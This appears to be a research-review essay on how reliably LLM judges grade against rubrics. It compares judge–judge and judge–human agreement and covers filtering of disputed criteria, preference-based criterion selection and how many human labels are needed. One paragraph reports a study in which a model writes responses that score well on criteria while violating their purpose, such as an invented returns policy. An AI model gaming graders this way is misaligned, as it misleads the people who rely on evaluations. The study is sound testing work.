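The problem is hardest to avoid with words whose meaning people dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions differ on what counts as legitimate, but a judge has to choose one interpretation to give a grade. Rewriting the rubric to remove the ambiguity makes every judge choose the same interpretation. The rule revisions by He and colleagues carried the same risk because they rewarded consistent verdicts without checking them against the author's intention.

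### What the judges have in common

Judges can also agree with each other for the wrong reasons even when nobody has edited the rubric. Mukherjee and colleagues studied 42 judges, but their clearest evidence comes from the five that scored Indian-language answers that three people also scored. The table shows average correlations between individual raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
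|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88 percent |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66 percent |
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58 percent |

On the last two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did. But the third column shows that the two groups were partly rewarding different things, so the first two columns alone are not enough to conclude that the judges could replace the people.

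A standard correction from test theory estimates how different those things were. Each rater's individual errors lower all three correlations. If the errors are independent, dividing the judge–person correlation by the square root of the product of the other two removes their effect:

0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357) = 0.58

This is the estimated correlation between what the judges have in common and what the people have in common on acceptable language. A value of 1 would mean that both groups share a standard. The estimates for hallucinations and task quality are 0.67 and 0.83.

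Mukherjee and colleagues present their results as angles. They treat each rater's scores, minus that rater's average, as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation, so 0 degrees means a perfect correlation and 90 degrees means none. On acceptable language, a judge's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25, which is an angle of about 75 degrees. The third person's angle from the same average was 64 degrees.

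For a single criterion, the angle contains no more information than the correlation, but it makes the effect of a remedy easier to see. If a judge uses too narrow a range of scores, stretching them lengthens its arrow without turning it. Training had roughly this effect on three open models that graded medical advice. The spread of their scores grew from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but the angle stayed at 87 to 88 degrees. Averaging the scores of several judges turns the arrow, but only towards the direction the judges share.

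The judges came closest to people on task quality, the only criterion with checkable requirements. This is limited evidence that those requirements were the reason. In Bengali, the judges' correlation with each other exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227, but in Telugu the difference was only 0.005.

Mukherjee and colleagues also looked at individual medical answers and found that the judges rewarded medical completeness, while people valued reassurance and advice that a patient could afford. If a rubric's only criterion is that an answer be "helpful", it can be interpreted either way.

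### Shared cues and shared mistakes

Judges may also agree because they respond to the same surface features, such as neat formatting and a confident tone. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investor pitch for a proposed after-school tutoring company in China. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3. Both praised its professional presentation, and neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

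The researchers then had each judge write down relevant knowledge and its likely biases, create a rubric from them, and grade again. Claude's score fell to 6.5, GPT-5.1's was 3.7, and Gemini's stayed at 9.9. The judges now agreed less, although two of them had detected a serious problem with the business.

Across 100 writing tasks, the same procedure lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by another. Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement was based largely on surface features. But the procedure also replaced a shared checklist with a separate rubric for each judge, which would lower agreement even if the original grades had been sound.

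A follow-up test in the same study suggests that the separate rubrics explain most of the fall in agreement. When the judges wrote their rubrics independently, the average correlation was 0.24. When they had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own scoring criteria, it rose to 0.62, close to the 0.66 with the original checklist. Sharing a list of headings can therefore make judges agree much more, even when they write their own criteria. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which set of scores was more accurate.

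*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text, and checked all four against human labels. On all seven sets of items with ordered scores, the models agreed more with each other than with the labels. For essays by language learners, average weighted kappa was 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and labels.

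The models also made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. A panel of these models would therefore seldom correct Jev's confident errors.

The rubrics may explain part of the shared error. On those seven sets, the models used versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had written, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's own instructions. Any difference between the two texts would push all the models' scores away from the human scores in the same direction. Jev and the LLM judges also gave lower scores than people on average on six of the seven sets, so some of the shared error may come from stricter scoring.

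### Dropping criteria or asking people

A team can also discard disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often all the judges agree on it:

(outputs on which all judges agree + 1) / (outputs graded + 2)

If the judges agree on nine of ten outputs, the criterion scores (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83. If they agree on seven, it scores 8/12, or 0.67. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a criterion from getting a perfect score after only a few outputs. With a cut-off of 0.80, only the first criterion stays.

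On a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the labels from 0.60 to 0.74. Discarding disputed criteria can raise agreement without improving any verdict, just as leaving out hard items can, so this increase may not be the gain that Han and Kim failed to find.

The filter may discard the criteria that matter most. On two sets of financial tasks, it kept only 286 of 624 criteria in one and 81 of 195 in the other. If a rubric for medical advice loses the criterion "conveys the right degree of urgency" because judges disagree about it, a dangerous answer could get full marks on the remaining criteria.

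On the legal tasks, agreement among judges on a criterion was also a poor guide to whether they agreed with people, with a correlation of only 0.13 across criteria. The correlation was 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks, but the reference labels there came from language models. The judges gave positive verdicts on the legal tasks 56 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for people. Chen and colleagues note that the filter doesn't fully remove this mismatch.

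Human preferences provide the information that judges lack, and *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose criteria. It starts with pairs of responses for which people have already picked the better one. A model proposes criteria that distinguish the responses, and a judge scores both responses on each criterion. The method keeps a criterion only if the response people preferred scores higher often enough. For example, it would drop brevity if that criterion separated many pairs but favoured the preferred response only half the time.

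Choosing criteria this way raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences on new pairs from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, while alpha among judges fell from 0.53 to 0.50. A team choosing rubrics by agreement among judges would have rejected the more accurate one.

Roy and colleagues also compared rubrics from other methods. The rubric with the lowest alpha (0.32) had the highest accuracy (68.7 percent), while the rubric with the highest alpha (0.58) reached 68.2 percent. These accuracies are too close to show that low agreement helps, and the low-alpha rubric's criteria applied to only about 3 percent of prompts, which may have affected its alpha. But the comparison gives no reason to expect that raising alpha will improve accuracy.

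Agreement doesn't protect a rubric from manipulation either. Roy and colleagues had a model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, such as a fluent answer that invents a shop's returns policy. A second model checked whether the high-scoring responses were exploits. Editing the criteria to block such responses cut the share that succeeded from 46 to 36 percent, while agreement (alpha) barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52. The second model's checks were imperfect, as a majority of human annotators agreed with it in 73 percent of the cases it flagged as exploits.

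However, this approach needs human data. Roy and colleagues used 1,000 pairs from each dataset to find and select criteria. That is practical for a company with a large collection of user preferences, but less so for a team with a new rubric and no labels.

### When agreement among judges is useful

Disagreement among judges is a good way to find items that need a person's attention. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27 percent of cases where two LLM judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed (about 3 percent). A team with a small budget for human grading would do well to start with the cases where the judges disagree.

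In the same benchmark, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. People who saw only the disputed answers would miss those errors, so human review should also include answers on which the judges agree.

Agreement among judges is more reassuring once a team has compared those judges with people on the same criterion. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three judges rate the stance of written answers and three people rate 200 of the same answers. The average correlation was 0.79 between two judges and 0.77 between two people, and the judges' median score correlated at 0.85 with the people's median. If medians behave roughly like averages, correcting for individual raters' errors raises this to about 0.93, which estimates the correlation between the judges' shared standard and the people's. The corresponding figure for acceptable language in the Indian study was 0.58. Close agreement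 among the *Framing the Narrative* judges on similar texts would therefore be decent evidence that people would agree with them too.

As in the earlier comparisons with a held-out person, judges and people need to be measured against the same human scores. After making this correction, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that people did better than judges overall on three benchmarks.

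The comparison also requires people who agree with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), kappa between a non-expert and a professional annotation team was only 0.17. Every pair of models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with either set of human labels. When human labels are this inconsistent, neither the models' agreement with each other nor their low agreement with people shows whether the models were right.

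### How many labels settle a disputed reading?

Han and Kim recommend using judges to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original annotation instructions to decide what those clauses mean. If the rubric's author is available, asking them is quickest. Otherwise, a team can write out the two competing readings, pick items that would get opposite verdicts under them, and have people grade those items using the original wording.

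If most people share a reading, a few labels are enough to identify it. The table shows how often a majority of independent labels would match the more common reading.

| Share of labels that follow the more common reading | 5 labels | 9 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 99 percent | More than 99 percent |
| 80 percent | 94 percent | 98 percent |
| 60 percent | 68 percent | 73 percent |

Nine labels for each of the 23 clauses that Han and Kim rewrote would total 207, a modest amount of work. The labels for each clause should come from several people and cover different items, because nine labels from one person would show only how that person reads the clause.

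If the labels split almost evenly, collecting more of them may not help. In the study of scientific questions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o disagreed on 42 items. The professional team sided with GPT-4.1 on 18 of these and with GPT-4o on 13, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance almost half the time. When people are this divided about a clause, the team writing the rubric has to choose a reading and state it as a default rule.

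The labels also have to come from the right people. In Narayanan's comparison, one crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not grading at random. But the experts' average score predicted the crowdworkers' average no better than the judge did. Using a model 64 times larger raised the judge's correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with crowdworkers near zero. Nine labels from the wrong group could therefore firmly establish a reading of a clause that the rubric's users would reject.

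Choosing between two readings takes far fewer labels than adjusting a judge's scores. Mukherjee and colleagues tried to rescale judges' scores to match people's, but with fewer than about 40 human-rated answers, they couldn't rule out zero correlation between the rescaled scores and people's. Putting human-rated examples in the prompt worked better. It brought a fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter model to a correlation of 0.184 with people, above GPT-5.5's 0.123, though both are very low.

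*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges, drew 506 cases for human labelling from those on which LLM judges disagreed. This is an efficient way to collect hard cases, but measuring the judges' overall accuracy also requires human grades for a random sample of items on which they agree.
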